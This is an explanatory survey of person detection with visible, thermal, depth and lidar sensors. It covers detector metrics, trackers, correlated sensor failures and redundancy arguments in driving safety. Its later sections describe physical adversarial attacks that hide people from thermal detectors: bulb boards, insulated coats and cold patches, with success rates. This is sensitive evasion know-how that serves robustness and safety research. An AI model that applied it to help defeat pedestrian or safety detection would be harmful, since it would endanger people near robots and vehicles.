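# Whether thermal, depth or lidar input makes learned person detection robust

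## What each sensor measures and how a missed person is counted

A person detector is a trained neural network that takes in sensor data, usually a camera image, and marks each person in it with a box and a confidence score. Cars use person detectors to brake for pedestrians, surveillance systems use them to raise alarms, and mobile robots use them to slow down or stop near people. The networks do well on data that resemble their training images but worse in the dark, in bad weather or on unusual clothing. Researchers have also known since 2019 that a printed pattern can make a detector miss the person carrying it. A common remedy is to add a second kind of sensor, such as a thermal camera, a depth camera or a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), in the hope that whatever causes one sensor to miss a person won't affect the other. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes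 from driving and surveillance, and little comes from robots that work next to people.

### From image to "person" or "no person"

YOLOv2, the detector that Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé attacked in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), is a good example of the mechanism. The network processes the image in a single pass and reduces it to a grid with one cell for every 32 pixels along each side. Each cell makes five predictions. Each prediction has a box (position, width and height), an objectness score, which estimates the probability that the box contains any object, and one score for each class, such as "person". An image of 416 by 416 pixels yields 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidate boxes, nearly all of them empty. Software then turns the scores into one confidence value per box, discards every box below a chosen threshold and merges duplicates. Other detectors, such as Faster R-CNN,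 first propose regions and then classify them, but also output boxes and scores.

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector reports a person who scores 0.52 and misses one who scores 0.48. An attacker therefore only needs to push a person's score below the threshold, without making the network mistake the person for something else. Lowering the threshold finds more people but also produces more false alarms.

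Thys and colleagues did this with a patch about 40 cm square, optimised to lower the detector's scores. They pasted it digitally onto people in a set of test photographs. At a threshold of 0.4, the share of people that YOLOv2 still found dropped from 100% to 26.46%, while a patch of random noise left it at 87.14%. (The starting figure is 100% because the detector's own output on the clean photographs served as the correct answer.) A printed copy also worked in front of a real camera, but the evidence is video footage, not a count. The patch transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN. In the digital tests in *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026), Thys and colleagues' 2019 patch hid people in 12.6% of cases, no better than random camouflage (12.8%). The *AdvTiles* pattern, which covers the whole outfit, averaged 86.2% across several detectors.

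### What the sensors record

A print on a shirt matters with a visible-light camera because the camera records little except reflected light. Thermal, depth and lidar sensors measure different physical quantities, and each misses some information.

| Sensor | What it records of a person | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Visible camera | Reflected light in three colours: skin, clothing, printed texture, outline | Heat and direct distance; most detail in the dark |
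| Near-infrared camera | Reflected light just beyond red, at night often from its own lamp: texture and outline | Colour, heat, direct distance |
| Thermal camera | Long-wave infrared that skin and clothing emit: a silhouette, by day or night | Colour, printed texture, direct distance; usually has fewer pixels |
| Depth camera | A distance for each pixel: the shape of the body's surface | Colour and heat; accuracy falls with range |
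| Lidar | 3D points where laser pulses hit the body: position and coarse shape | Colour, heat and fine detail; points thin out with range |

Bie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Pedestrian Detection with Uncertain Modality*, collected 8,281 matched sets of visible, near-infrared and thermal images over three seasons. They included near-infrared because a thermal silhouette lacks the texture that helps a detector tell a person from a similar shape. In their winter thermal images, some people's upper bodies have faded because heavy coats keep the heat in.

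*Cross-Modal Analysis of Human Detection for Robotics* (Linder, Vaskevicius and colleagues at Bosch, 2021), a warehouse study, is the most relevant comparison for robots. Its mobile platform carried a combined colour and depth camera, a 3D lidar and a 2D safety laser. The safety laser scans one horizontal plane close to the floor, so it records a person as a few points on the legs, and a pushcart or a broom can hide even those. The 3D lidar gave no useful data beyond 15 m. When trained on recordings from cars, the 3D lidar detectors did worse in some scenes than methods for the much simpler 2D laser. Linder and colleagues attribute this to differences in sensor resolution, in mounting height and between streets and indoor spaces. Results from driving therefore need caution when used as evidence about robots.

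### Where the channels come together

Suppose a person walks towards a mobile robot with a visible-light camera and a thermal camera. Each camera supplies one channel, and designers can combine the channels at several points.

With early fusion, the robot stacks the thermal image onto the three colour layers of the visible image and feeds all four to a single network. The pixels have to line up, or the person's warm outline will sit beside the visible one. With mid fusion, each image first passes through its own layers, which extract features such as edges and body parts, and the network merges the two sets of features before it predicts any boxes. The colour-and-depth detector of Linder and colleagues uses mid fusion. With late fusion, two networks each produce boxes and scores, which are then merged into one result.

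Independent channels also require two complete detectors, but only a fixed rule uses their outputs to decide whether the robot brakes. Under the either-channel rule, the robot treats a person as present if either channel reports one. Suppose the visible detector gives an approaching person a score of 0.2, perhaps because of the print on a jacket, and the thermal detector gives 0.7. A late-fusion step that averages the scores gets 0.45 and misses the person at a threshold of 0.5. The either-channel rule detects the person, but it also makes the robot stop for false alarms from either detector.

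### The metrics

A person counts as missed when no detection matches them closely enough to be a hit. The usual test takes the area shared by the detector's box and a human annotator's box, and divides it by the total area the two boxes cover. A value of 0.5 or more normally counts as a hit. Linder and colleagues instead required the estimated position to be within 0.5 m of the true one on the floor, which suits a robot better.

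Recall is the share of people present that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are people. As the threshold falls, recall rises and precision usually drops. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, so it summarizes the detector's performance over all thresholds. A robot runs at one threshold, where two detectors with equal average precision can perform quite differently. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precisions for all object classes, so it can rise even when average precision for people falls. With two classes, if average precision rises from 80 to 90 for cars and falls from 70 to 64 for people, mAP rises from 75 to 77.

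The results also depend on which people the tester leaves out. Linder and colleagues did not score people hit by fewer than seven lidar points. That is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but a robot would still have to stop for those people.

Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacked target goes undetected at a stated threshold. It equals 100% minus recall on the same cases at the same threshold. The figure is hard to compare across papers for at least three reasons.

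- **The threshold varies.** Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, ignored boxes with a confidence of 0.5 or less. By that count, one printed shirt and pair of trousers hid two actors from Faster R-CNN in 96.06% of images, and in more than 64.84% when any of nine defences was in place. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, set the bar at 0.6, and a higher bar makes more people count as hidden.
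- **Some of the "successes" are ordinary misses.** In the real recordings of Zhu and colleagues, people in plain clothes already went undetected in 9.4% to 19.6% of cases, depending on the detector. In the *AdvTiles* simulations of Wang and colleagues, the rate for random camouflage climbed from 16.8% at 3 m to 32.2% at 9 m.
- **An average over views can mislead.** Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, placed patches in 3D reconstructions of real scenes and moved the virtual camera around. A patch that worked from its original viewpoint often failed outside a narrow range of distances and angles.

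### A missed frame and a missed stop

These figures all count individual images, but a robot receives a stream of images and has to make one decision in time. In the example of the walking person, the camera delivers 10 frames per second and the gap closes from 10 m at 1 m per second. The robot must register the person by the time 2 m remain, which is at frame 80 of 100. Tracking software between the detector and the brakes links detections from frame to frame, so that one false box does not stop the machine. In this example, the tracker confirms a person after 4 consecutive detections and drops the person after 6 consecutive misses. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) took these settings from the driving software Baidu Apollo in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*.

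| Frames missed | Miss rate | What the tracker does | Result at 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–70 | 70% | Confirms the person at frame 74, with 2.6 m left | The robot stops |
| 31–100 | 70% | Confirms at frame 4, drops the person at frame 36 | The robot drives on |
| 71–80 | 10% | Drops the person at frame 76, confirms again at frame 84 | The robot reacts 0.4 m too late |

A 70% miss rate can therefore be harmless even though a 10% miss rate can be dangerous, because the outcome depends as much on the stopping rule as on the pattern of misses. If every frame had an independent 70% chance of a miss, this tracker would fail to confirm the person within the first 80 frames in about 64% of approaches. With the same misses, a robot that stopped on any single detection would almost never overlook the person, but it would also stop for every false detection.

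Wang, Luo and colleagues found the same gap in a driving simulator. They filmed printed stop signs that carried published attack patterns, measured how often detectors missed them at each distance, and used those rates to simulate a car with a tracker, a planner and brakes. The strongest attack had an average success rate of 71.2%, yet the car never overran the stop line in ten runs at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 mph. The misses were mostly at long range, and the car was tracking the sign by the time it had to brake.

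Pedestrians fared worse. With a published adversarial T-shirt and the detector YOLOv3, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in none of ten runs at 25 mph, half at 30 mph and 80% at 35 mph. When the researchers redesigned the shirt's pattern to account for braking distance, the collision rate across all detectors and speeds rose from about 47% to 82%. A warehouse robot at walking pace should be safer than a car at 25 mph because it needs less room to stop, but the experiment did not include one.

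The simulation probably overstates the car's performance in one respect. It dropped detections at random within each distance band, independently in each frame, but real misses seem to come in runs. *AdvSerial* (2026), by Huang, Ren and colleagues, lists physical detection rates by posture. For one set of adversarial clothes, the detector found a walking wearer in 53.28% of cases but a standing one in only 8.42%. Someone who stands still in a robot's path could thus stay below the threshold for many frames in a row, which makes a tracker drop a person.

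### Three separate questions about an added sensor

Comparing recall or average precision on ordinary recordings, with and without the extra channel, shows whether the added sensor is useful. Testing whether it is hard to fool requires attacking the sensor or the fused network and measuring how often the attack succeeds. A thermal camera could find many more people at night and still be easy to deceive, so better detection on ordinary recordings is little evidence that the sensor is hard to fool.

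The hardest question to answer from published figures is whether the sensor fails independently of the camera, because the answer depends on how often both miss the same person at the same moment. In the plain-clothes recordings of Zhu and colleagues, the separate visible detector missed 9.4% of cases and the separate thermal detector missed 11.6%. If these misses were unrelated, both detectors would miss together in 0.094 × 0.116, or about 1.1%, of cases, and the either-channel rule would cut the miss rate to about a ninth of the camera's own. If the thermal detector missed everyone the visible detector missed, perhaps because they were far away or half hidden behind someone else, the joint rate would be 9.4% and the rule would gain nothing. Engineers call the failure of several channels from a single cause a common-cause failure. The two miss rates are compatible with either case.

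## Why a second sensor is expected to help

Thermal cameras and lidar don't record the colours of a printed pattern, so they should still work when the pattern defeats a visible-light camera. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, state the security claim most exactly. Combining sensors makes a self-driving car harder to fool if an attacker does not, or cannot, attack all of them at the same time, because the car can then, in theory, always rely on a sensor that was not attacked. According to Cao and colleagues, researchers generally believed that this condition held and therefore treated fusion as a general defence. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, report the same consensus and attribute it to the extra information, which lets a system check one sensor's detections against another's. Both groups set out to test this belief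 and built attacks that succeeded against systems using fusion.

Even if the condition holds, the lidar may detect a person when the camera doesn't, and the car then has to act on one of the two results without any information about which sensor is under attack. The either-channel rule always accepts the detection. A fused network has no such rule and weights the channels in whatever way worked on its training data.

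### Multiplying the failure rates

Some vehicle developers make a bolder, quantitative claim. Mobileye, which builds driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has built two development cars, one that drives on cameras alone and one on radar and lidar alone. As Mobileye's *True Redundancy* explains, each subsystem must sense everything around the car and build its own complete model of the scene, and the production car carries both. Mobileye states in its description of its safety methodology that the probability of missing a critical object is then the product of the two subsystems' separate probabilities. In Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy*, chief executive Amnon Shashua compares this to carrying both an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely the two are to crash at the same moment.

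*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) defends the same design with the example of mud covering the front camera. A system that merges camera, radar and lidar into one channel is built to need all three, so it probably can't interpret the road without the camera. A car with a second, complete channel can keep driving.

Much of the appeal of a second sensor is that it could reduce the testing needed. Mobileye estimates that validating a fused system takes hundreds of millions of hours of driving data, while validating its subsystems separately takes tens of thousands. If each subsystem makes a sensing error less than once in 30,000 hours, the two together should err no more than once in about 30,000 × 30,000 hours, or roughly a billion, according to an article carried by MacSurfer, a news site. But according to the same article,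 nobody has shown that the two kinds of failure are independent.

Even if the errors are independent, the two figures can't simply be multiplied, because hours times hours don't give hours. They first have to be converted to probabilities for a fixed period. Each subsystem then has a 1 in 30,000 chance of an error in any given hour, and the chance that both err in the same hour is 1 in 900 million. This overstates the risk from errors that last a split second, since two in the same hour would rarely coincide, and understates the risk from faults that go unnoticed for days. If each fault lasted 100 hours, two would overlap about once in 4.5 million hours.

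The fullest argument for multiplication is in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which sets out the safety model that Mobileye uses. The target is one dangerous sensing mistake in a billion hours. Testing for that directly would mean recording 3.3 million cars for a year. The paper proposes three subsystems built on different technologies, with a majority vote on whether a situation is dangerous. It does not assume perfect independence. It assumes that any two subsystems fail together at most *c* times as often as independent ones would:

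P(both fail) ≤ *c* × P(first fails) × P(second fails)

If each subsystem's probabilities of missing a danger and of raising a false alarm are both at most *p*, the vote is wrong with probability at most 6*cp*². With *c* near 1, about 100,000 test examples per subsystem are enough to support the one-in-a-billion target.

So the argument depends on *c*. If *c* is 100, each subsystem has to be ten times as reliable, which takes about ten times as much test data. If the subsystems always fail together, *c* is 1/*p* and the vote brings no benefit. The paper supports a small *c* with physical reasoning, not measurements. Radar works in bad weather but makes errors around irrelevant metal objects, which don't affect a camera. Fog, rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but the paper predicts that the camera will miss objects and the lidar will detect objects that aren't there. This reasoning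 is plausible for many situations but would need checking for each pair of sensors.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which gives guidance on how to argue that a system is safe, also multiplies miss rates. In its worked example, two detectors on different cameras each find 85% of vehicles, and the template puts the chance that both miss one at 2% (0.15 × 0.15). It also calls for test results that demonstrate independence, and for more care when two algorithms share the same input. Without that evidence, the joint miss rate could be as high as 15%.

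### What the two miss rates leave open

Suppose the visible-light detector misses a person with probability *p* and the thermal detector with probability *q*. If the misses are independent, a robot that responds when either detector finds a person will miss that person with probability *pq*.

If the misses aren't independent, *p* and *q* only give a range for the joint miss rate, from max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) to min(*p*, *q*). The upper limit holds because the detectors can't both miss more often than the better one misses alone. The lower limit holds because the two sets of misses must overlap by at least *p* + *q* − 1 when *p* and *q* add up to more than 1, and otherwise need not overlap at all.

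Two very good detectors might each miss 1 person in 1,000, or 1,000 people over a million encounters. If their misses are independent, both should miss the same person about once. But the number of shared misses could be anywhere from zero, where each detector catches everyone the other misses, to 1,000, where the second sensor adds nothing.

The correlation between the misses, written ρ, fixes where in that range the answer falls. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. The exact relation is

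P(both miss) = *pq* + ρ × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

When the two rates are equal and small, this is close to *p*² + ρ*p*, the form that Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) use in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* The second term is larger than the first when ρ is larger than *p*. With a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, a correlation of 0.001 doubles the joint miss rate compared with independent misses.

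| Correlation of misses | People missed by both, per million | Improvement over one detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 times |
| 0.01 | 11 | 91 times |
| 0.1 | 101 | 10 times |
| 0.25 | 251 | 4 times |
| 0.6 | 600 | 1.7 times |
| 1 | 1,000 | none |

The better the individual detectors are, the more the correlation matters. Halving both miss rates cuts the joint rate to a quarter under independence, but only to about half at a correlation of 0.25. Even an engineer who knows *p* and *q* to three decimal places can't estimate the joint rate well without a good estimate of ρ.

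### Where shared misses come from

The most obvious reason sensors fail together is a shared cause. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey of faults in cameras, lidar and radar, notes that fusion methods often assume sensors fail independently. That assumption is reasonable when sunlight blinds a camera but the radar keeps measuring. It is wrong when faulty software freezes or delays the data before fusion, or when the calibration that relates the sensors' positions is incorrect. With bad calibration, every sensor can seem to work even though their measurements no longer line up.

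Two working detectors can also miss the same person because some people are harder to detect than others. Suppose that in 1% of encounters the person is far away and half hidden, and each detector has a 9% chance of missing them. In the other 99%, each detector misses 1 person in 10,000. Within each group, the two detectors miss independently. Each detector's overall miss rate is still about 1 in 1,000, but both miss the same person about 81 times in a million encounters, instead of the one time expected if all their misses were independent. Nearly all of those shared misses come from the hard 1%. Using different types of sensor doesn't prevent this, because a pallet that hides someone's body from a visible camera also hides it from a thermal camera and a lidar.

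*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a collection of technical notes, calls the correlation of failures the key factor in how much diverse components help, and cites data from a NASA-funded software experiment of 1986. It adds that whether the failures are identical also matters. Two components that give different wrong answers reveal that something is wrong. But when two person detectors miss the same person, both outputs amount to "nobody there", so comparing them does not reveal the error.

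### What people have measured

Gottschalk and colleagues measured error correlation directly, though on toy problems. They trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters or tiny photographs of animals and machines, and counted how often both got the same image wrong. When both networks learned from the same training images, their errors had a correlation of 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs. Changing the network's architecture or its random starting values barely affected the correlation. Training the networks on separate images lowered it to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs.

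Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images into eight equal groups by the two networks' combined uncertainty. In the most certain group, the networks' errors coincided almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.99 to 1, compared with 0.23 to 0.45 in the least certain group. Some of the shared confident errors may just be wrong labels in the dataset. Even so, agreement between two highly confident networks is poor protection against both being wrong.

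Both networks were then penalised for failing on the same letter, to train them to make different mistakes. A strong penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%. The pair performed best with a mild penalty, at a correlation of about 0.5, but the gain was still less than one percentage point.

In the experiment that came closest to using different sensors, five networks each saw the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle. The average correlation between their errors dropped to about 0.25, a real improvement over networks that share an image. But all five were wrong together on about 3% of digits, about 30 times the roughly 0.1% predicted by multiplying their individual error rates.

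These numbers don't transfer to a thermal camera paired with a visible one. All five views came from the same kind of data, and two sensors that rely on different physics could do better. The networks were also wrong on a quarter of the digits, and a correlation at that error rate might not hold at 1 in 1,000. Gottschalk and colleagues say that their findings do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar. But the experiment does show that we can't assume errors are independent just because the inputs differ.

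Gottschalk and colleagues show that confirming that two detectors' misses are independent takes almost as many encounters as testing their joint miss rate directly. If each detector misses 1 person in 1,000, confirming that rate with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss. Directly confirming a joint miss rate of 1 in a million takes about 3 million. The smaller test is enough only if the misses are independent. For the product rule to be roughly right, their correlation must be no larger than about 0.001, and confirming that takes some 2.7 million encounters, even if the true correlation is exactly zero.

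The paper runs the same calculation for self-driving cars, to show that the perception system is safer than a human driver. In its most favourable scenario, a direct test needs 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Two independent subsystems would reduce that to 52.2 million, but a correlation of 0.01 between them raises it to 36.9 billion. That correlation is far below what the paper measured between networks trained in the ordinary way. This weakens the case for testing each subsystem separately and multiplying the failure rates much more than it weakens the case for a second sensor. A second sensor may well be nearly independent of the first, but short tests of each one can't establish that.

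There is less evidence from real sensors. *VaLID* (2024) compared lidar and camera detectors on KITTI, a standard set of driving recordings. The lidar detectors did better overall, but the camera detectors found some objects that a lidar detector had missed. The either-channel rule would therefore find more objects than lidar alone. How many more depends on how many objects both kinds of detector missed.

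*LiDAR and Camera Detection Fusion in a Real Time Industrial Multi-Sensor Collision Avoidance System* (2018) reports a less encouraging result from tests on an industrial vehicle, with marker beacons rather than people as targets. The lidar detector missed 6.10% of targets, the camera detector 2.40%, and the fused system also 2.40%. If the two detectors' misses had been independent and the system had accepted a detection from either one, it would have missed only about 0.15%. The fused system did not follow that rule. Its false positive rate was 6.69%, compared with 27.00% for the lidar, so it must have discarded many detections that only the lidar reported. The matching miss rates of the camera and the fused system therefore do not show that the lidar missed every target the camera missed.

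To settle the question, a count has to go object by object. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) moves in this direction by studying individual objects on which a camera detector and a lidar detector disagree. Software can easily find these disagreements without a human annotator, but the either-channel rule already handles them. When both detectors miss a person, they agree, so only an independent record of who was there can reveal the miss.

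### Gains on ordinary recordings

A second sensor can help a great deal on ordinary recordings of people. Bie and colleagues' three-channel dataset, TRNT, covers the hours from 8:00 to 22:00 and includes dark places without street or car lights. Most of the images come from ground level and about a tenth from a drone. Bie and colleagues trained on 7,026 of the image sets and tested on the other 1,255.

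Their network, AUNet, accepts any combination of the three channels. It passes every image through the same feature-extracting layers, and a small module then detects which channels are present. AUNet uses CLIP, a network pretrained on images and text, to emphasise regions that probably contain people and play down distractions such as street lamps. It then updates each available channel's features using those of the others, and merges them all before predicting boxes. This is mid fusion, so the scores below come from one combined network and do not directly test the either-channel rule.

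| Input | Average precision, 50% box overlap | Average precision, 75% box overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 77.0 | 22.0 |
| Near-infrared | 72.6 | 20.2 |
| Thermal | 92.8 | 52.2 |
| Visible and near-infrared | 91.6 | 49.6 |
| Visible and thermal | 96.1 | 66.3 |
| Near-infrared and thermal | 96.5 | 64.9 |
| All three | 97.1 | 67.8 |

Adding thermal to visible input raises the score by 19.1 points at 50% overlap. Replacing visible with thermal raises it by 15.8, so most of the improvement comes from using a better sensor for these scenes, and only 3.3 points come from using two. The clearest sign that channels complement each other is the result for visible plus near-infrared. Both are mediocre alone, but together they score within about a point of thermal alone.

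The benefit is larger on the stricter test, which requires 75% overlap between the detected box and the true one: adding visible to thermal input raises the score by 14 points. Much of this gain therefore comes from drawing tighter boxes around people the detector could already find with thermal alone. A tighter box helps a robot judge where someone is standing, but this matters less than detecting the person at all.

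The gain also depends on the fusion method. Bie and colleagues adapted five existing visible-thermal detectors to take all three channels. Three scored between 95.3 and 96.6 at 50% overlap. The other two, ProbEn and INSANet, scored 86.3 and 50.4, both worse than thermal alone. They attribute INSANet's result to its fixed weights for combining the channels. The adaptation may also have contributed, since neither method was designed for three inputs. By contrast, simply stacking the three sets of features, without AUNet's special modules, scored 96.1.

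Average precision pools everyone in the test images and every confidence threshold, so a score of 97.1 doesn't mean that the detector misses 2.9% of people, or that it will detect any particular person. Suppose that 1% of the people in a test set wear clothing that hides them from both channels. Recall falls by only one percentage point, but a robot working next to one of those people would fail to detect that person all day. A test set of 1,255 images is also too small to reveal rare problems, since a situation that occurs once in 1,000 images would appear about once. Because every image in TRNT contains at least one pedestrian, the scores don't measure how often a detector would stop a robot in an empty aisle.

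The average score is even less informative when someone is trying to evade the detector. TRNT varies the light, the season, the viewpoint and how much of a person is visible, and its scores weight those conditions by how often they occur in the recordings. An attacker looks for a condition in which the detector fails and produces it every time. A clothing pattern that no one wore during the recordings has no effect on the average, however well it hides the wearer from the detector.

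## How thermal person detectors fail

In Bie and colleagues' recordings, most of the improvement came from the thermal camera alone, because people are usually warmer than their surroundings. A thermal detector can miss a person when that temperature difference shrinks. It can also miss someone who is clearly warm if the pattern of warm and cool areas on their body is unlike those in its training images.

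### What sets the brightness of a thermal pixel

Every surface emits infrared radiation, and a warmer surface emits more. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, each square metre of surface emits

power = ε × σ × *T*⁴

where *T* is the surface temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15) and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity, ε, is a number between 0 and 1 that compares the surface with a perfect emitter at the same temperature. Skin, cloth, paint and plastic mostly have emissivities of about 0.9 or more, while that of polished metal can be below 0.1.

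A surface that emits poorly also absorbs poorly, and an opaque surface reflects whatever it doesn't absorb. So the camera also receives a share, 1 − ε, of the radiation that the surroundings send out at their own temperature, *T*ₛ:

power leaving the surface = ε × σ × *T*⁴ + (1 − ε) × σ × *T*ₛ⁴

Suppose the surface of a worker's jacket and the polished metal flask on their belt are both at 30 °C, while the rest of the room is at 20 °C.

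| Surface | Emits (W/m²) | Reflects (W/m²) | Total (W/m²) | Looks as warm as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacket at 30 °C, emissivity 0.95 | 455 | 21 | 476 | 29.5 °C |
| Flask at 30 °C, emissivity 0.10 | 48 | 377 | 425 | 21.0 °C |
| Surroundings at 20 °C | – | – | 419 | 20.0 °C |

The jacket and the flask are equally warm, but the flask looks 8.5 °C cooler and nearly matches the wall behind it. (A thermal camera records only part of the infrared range, usually wavelengths of about 8 to 14 micrometres, so the real figures would differ somewhat.)

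Subtracting the radiation of the surroundings leaves the contrast between the surface and its background:

contrast = ε × σ × (*T*⁴ − *T*ₛ⁴)

This comes to 57 W/m² for the jacket and 6 W/m² for the flask. A person fades from a thermal image if their surface is close in temperature to the surroundings or emits poorly. Temperature is usually easier to change. Cooling the jacket's surface by 5 °C halves its contrast, while achieving the same effect through emissivity would require lowering it from 0.95 to less than 0.5.

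### Why a printed pattern mostly disappears

Dyes and inks change how cloth reflects visible light, but they barely change its emissivity in the long-wave infrared. Suppose the dark parts of a print have an emissivity of 0.95 and the light parts 0.93. In the same room, the radiation from the two differs by 1.2 W/m², which is equivalent to a temperature difference of 0.2 °C and is about a fiftieth of the contrast between the jacket and the wall. The thermal image therefore lacks the sharp edges and strong colours that mislead a visible-light detector, though a sensitive camera might record a faint trace of the print. In strong sunlight the trace could grow, because dark areas absorb more light and warm up.

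The main benefit of thermal input is that an attacker has to change the temperature or emissivity of parts of the body's surface, rather than wear a printed pattern. Heat also spreads sideways through cloth, which blurs fine detail in the attacker's pattern.

A thermal image has a single grey channel and little texture, so the detector has to recognise people mainly by their outline and the pattern of warm and cool areas inside it. Smooth shapes can disrupt both cues, and they are the easiest shapes to produce with warm or cold objects.

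### From a board of light bulbs to ordinary-looking clothes

In *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021) started by applying the method of Thys and colleagues to grey thermal images. The resulting patch worked on digital images, but it was fine grey noise that they couldn't reproduce with physical heat sources. They then limited the patch to smooth warm spots, each matching the thermal image of a small light bulb. On digital test images, this patch cut the average precision of the detector YOLOv3 by 64.12%, compared with 29.69% for a plain patch of the same size.

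The physical test used bulbs mounted on a board that a person could hold. Several people walked the same route three times, once with the bulb board, once with a blank board and once with nothing, at distances of 3 to 15 m. Each condition supplied 1,853 frames from ten indoor and ten outdoor scenes. Average precision fell by 34.48% with the bulbs and by 14.91% with the blank board, so much of the drop came from holding a board in front of the body, as someone carrying a carton would, and the warm spots added about 20 percentage points.

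The board also worked only from the front. *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2022) replaced it with a garment in which insulating material keeps some areas cooler than others. Five volunteers each wore four kinds of clothing and turned on the spot at 3, 5 and 7 m from the camera. Each kind appeared in 900 frames.

| Clothing | Fall in YOLOv3's average precision |
|---|---|
| Optimised pattern of insulation | 64.6% |
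| Random pattern of insulation | 28.3% |
| Insulation everywhere | 22.8% |
| Ordinary clothes | 4.0% |

The fully insulated garment blocked the most body heat but reduced detection the least of the three insulated ones. A person wearing it still appears as a continuous shape of the right size, with a warm head above. A patchwork of warm and cool areas breaks up the torso, which apparently makes the person harder for the network to detect than a merely dimmer torso does.

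The garment had visible blocks on the outside. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) later moved the insulation inside a coat, so that the coat looks ordinary to a visible-light camera. The insulation probably still shows up in thermal images because the cloth over it receives less body heat and stays cooler. They instead attribute the effect to the penetrating ability of infrared imaging, but long-wave infrared mostly doesn't pass through clothing.

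In the best-controlled of the thermal attacks, the same eight volunteers wore each kind of clothing in the same positions. Zhu and colleagues took 6,000 images from 100 videos (half shot indoors), labelled them by hand and ran the detector YOLOv9 on them with a threshold of 0.7. When volunteers wore a coat with an optimised arrangement of insulation, the detector missed them 80.11% of the time indoors and 76.85% outdoors. When the same amount of insulation was arranged randomly, it missed them 26.53% and 23.03% of the time. When they wore ordinary clothes, it missed them 7.12% and 8.38% of the time. Optimising the arrangement therefore raised the miss rate by more than 50 percentage points over random placement.

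The coat still worked well in different weather and after hours of wear. Its success rate was 78.08% in sunshine and 74.58% in fog, and it fell from 83.17% to 77.83% over five hours. When a standing wearer crossed their arms, covering part of the chest, the rate dropped to 60.79%. Success also depended on the detector. The coat optimised against YOLOv9 hid its wearer from YOLOv8 in 50.11% of cases, but from DINO, a transformer-based detector, in only 18.55%. A second coat, optimised jointly against three detectors that included neither YOLOv8 nor DINO, raised these rates to 68.33% and 57.29%.

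Distance matters most for a robot. Both garments lost much of their effect once the wearer was more than 7 or 8 m away, because the pattern became too small in the image. A robot might therefore detect the wearer at 10 m and lose them as it approaches, just when it has to brake. With the settings described earlier, the tracker drops a person after six missed frames in a row.

Zhu and colleagues also made a garment that used built-in heating elements instead of insulation. Such garments can hide a person, but unlike insulation and cold patches, they need a power supply and careful control. According to *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023), an insulated area appears in the image as an almost uniform grey, so an attacker can vary only its outline and position. This leaves far fewer options than a colour print does, and few enough to search by trial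 and error.

### Attacks without access to the network

The bulb board and the two garments were white-box attacks, in which the designers used the target network's internals to calculate which changes would lower its scores. A black-box attacker only submits images to the network and reads the scores it returns.

Hu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Infrared Blocks*, tested warm and cold blocks worn under clothing. In digital tests against YOLOv3, arrangements found by search hid 49.2% of people, while randomly placed blocks of the same number and size hid 44.6%. The search added less than five percentage points, so most of the effect came from having warm or cold blocks on the body at all. With the white-box coat, by contrast, the arrangement produced most of the effect.

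In physical tests at 28 combinations of distance and viewing angle, the attack's success rate ranged from 40.8% to 100% and averaged about 87%. Hu and colleagues also list the average precision for each combination, which is often inconsistent with the success rate. At one angle at 8.6 m, the attack succeeded in 86.4% of cases although average precision was still 100%. Since average precision covers all thresholds, the detector was probably still finding these people but giving them scores below the threshold, so a lower threshold might have recovered them.

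*Adversarial Infrared Geometry* (2024) reduced the attack to three simple cold shapes. In physical tests at 2 to 6 m, with a threshold of 0.5, the best shape had an average success rate of 96.2%, and the other two about 61%. Combining the best shape with either of the others lowered the average to 59.7% or 46.6%, so covering more of the body did not guarantee success. In digital tests, the best shape reached 100% after an average of only 2.6 queries to the detector. With so little optimisation, nearly any version of that shape must have worked.

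Part of the explanation may be that a small training set made these detectors unusually easy to disrupt. Both of these studies and the bulb-board study used YOLOv3 detectors trained on the same 710 thermal images. When Hu and colleagues retrained theirs with random warm and cold blocks added to the images, the attack's digital success rate fell from 49.2% to 14.9%. Average precision on ordinary test images also rose, from 90.7% to 95.4%, which suggests that the original training images had too little variety.

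### A universal pattern and its 92.59%

Earlier black-box attacks mostly fitted a new arrangement to each person or image, which is impractical outside a laboratory. In *Thermal Topology Collapse*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched for a single arrangement of cold patches that would work on everyone. They report a 92.59% success rate in physical tests, which were much narrower in scope than their digital tests on five datasets and nine detectors.

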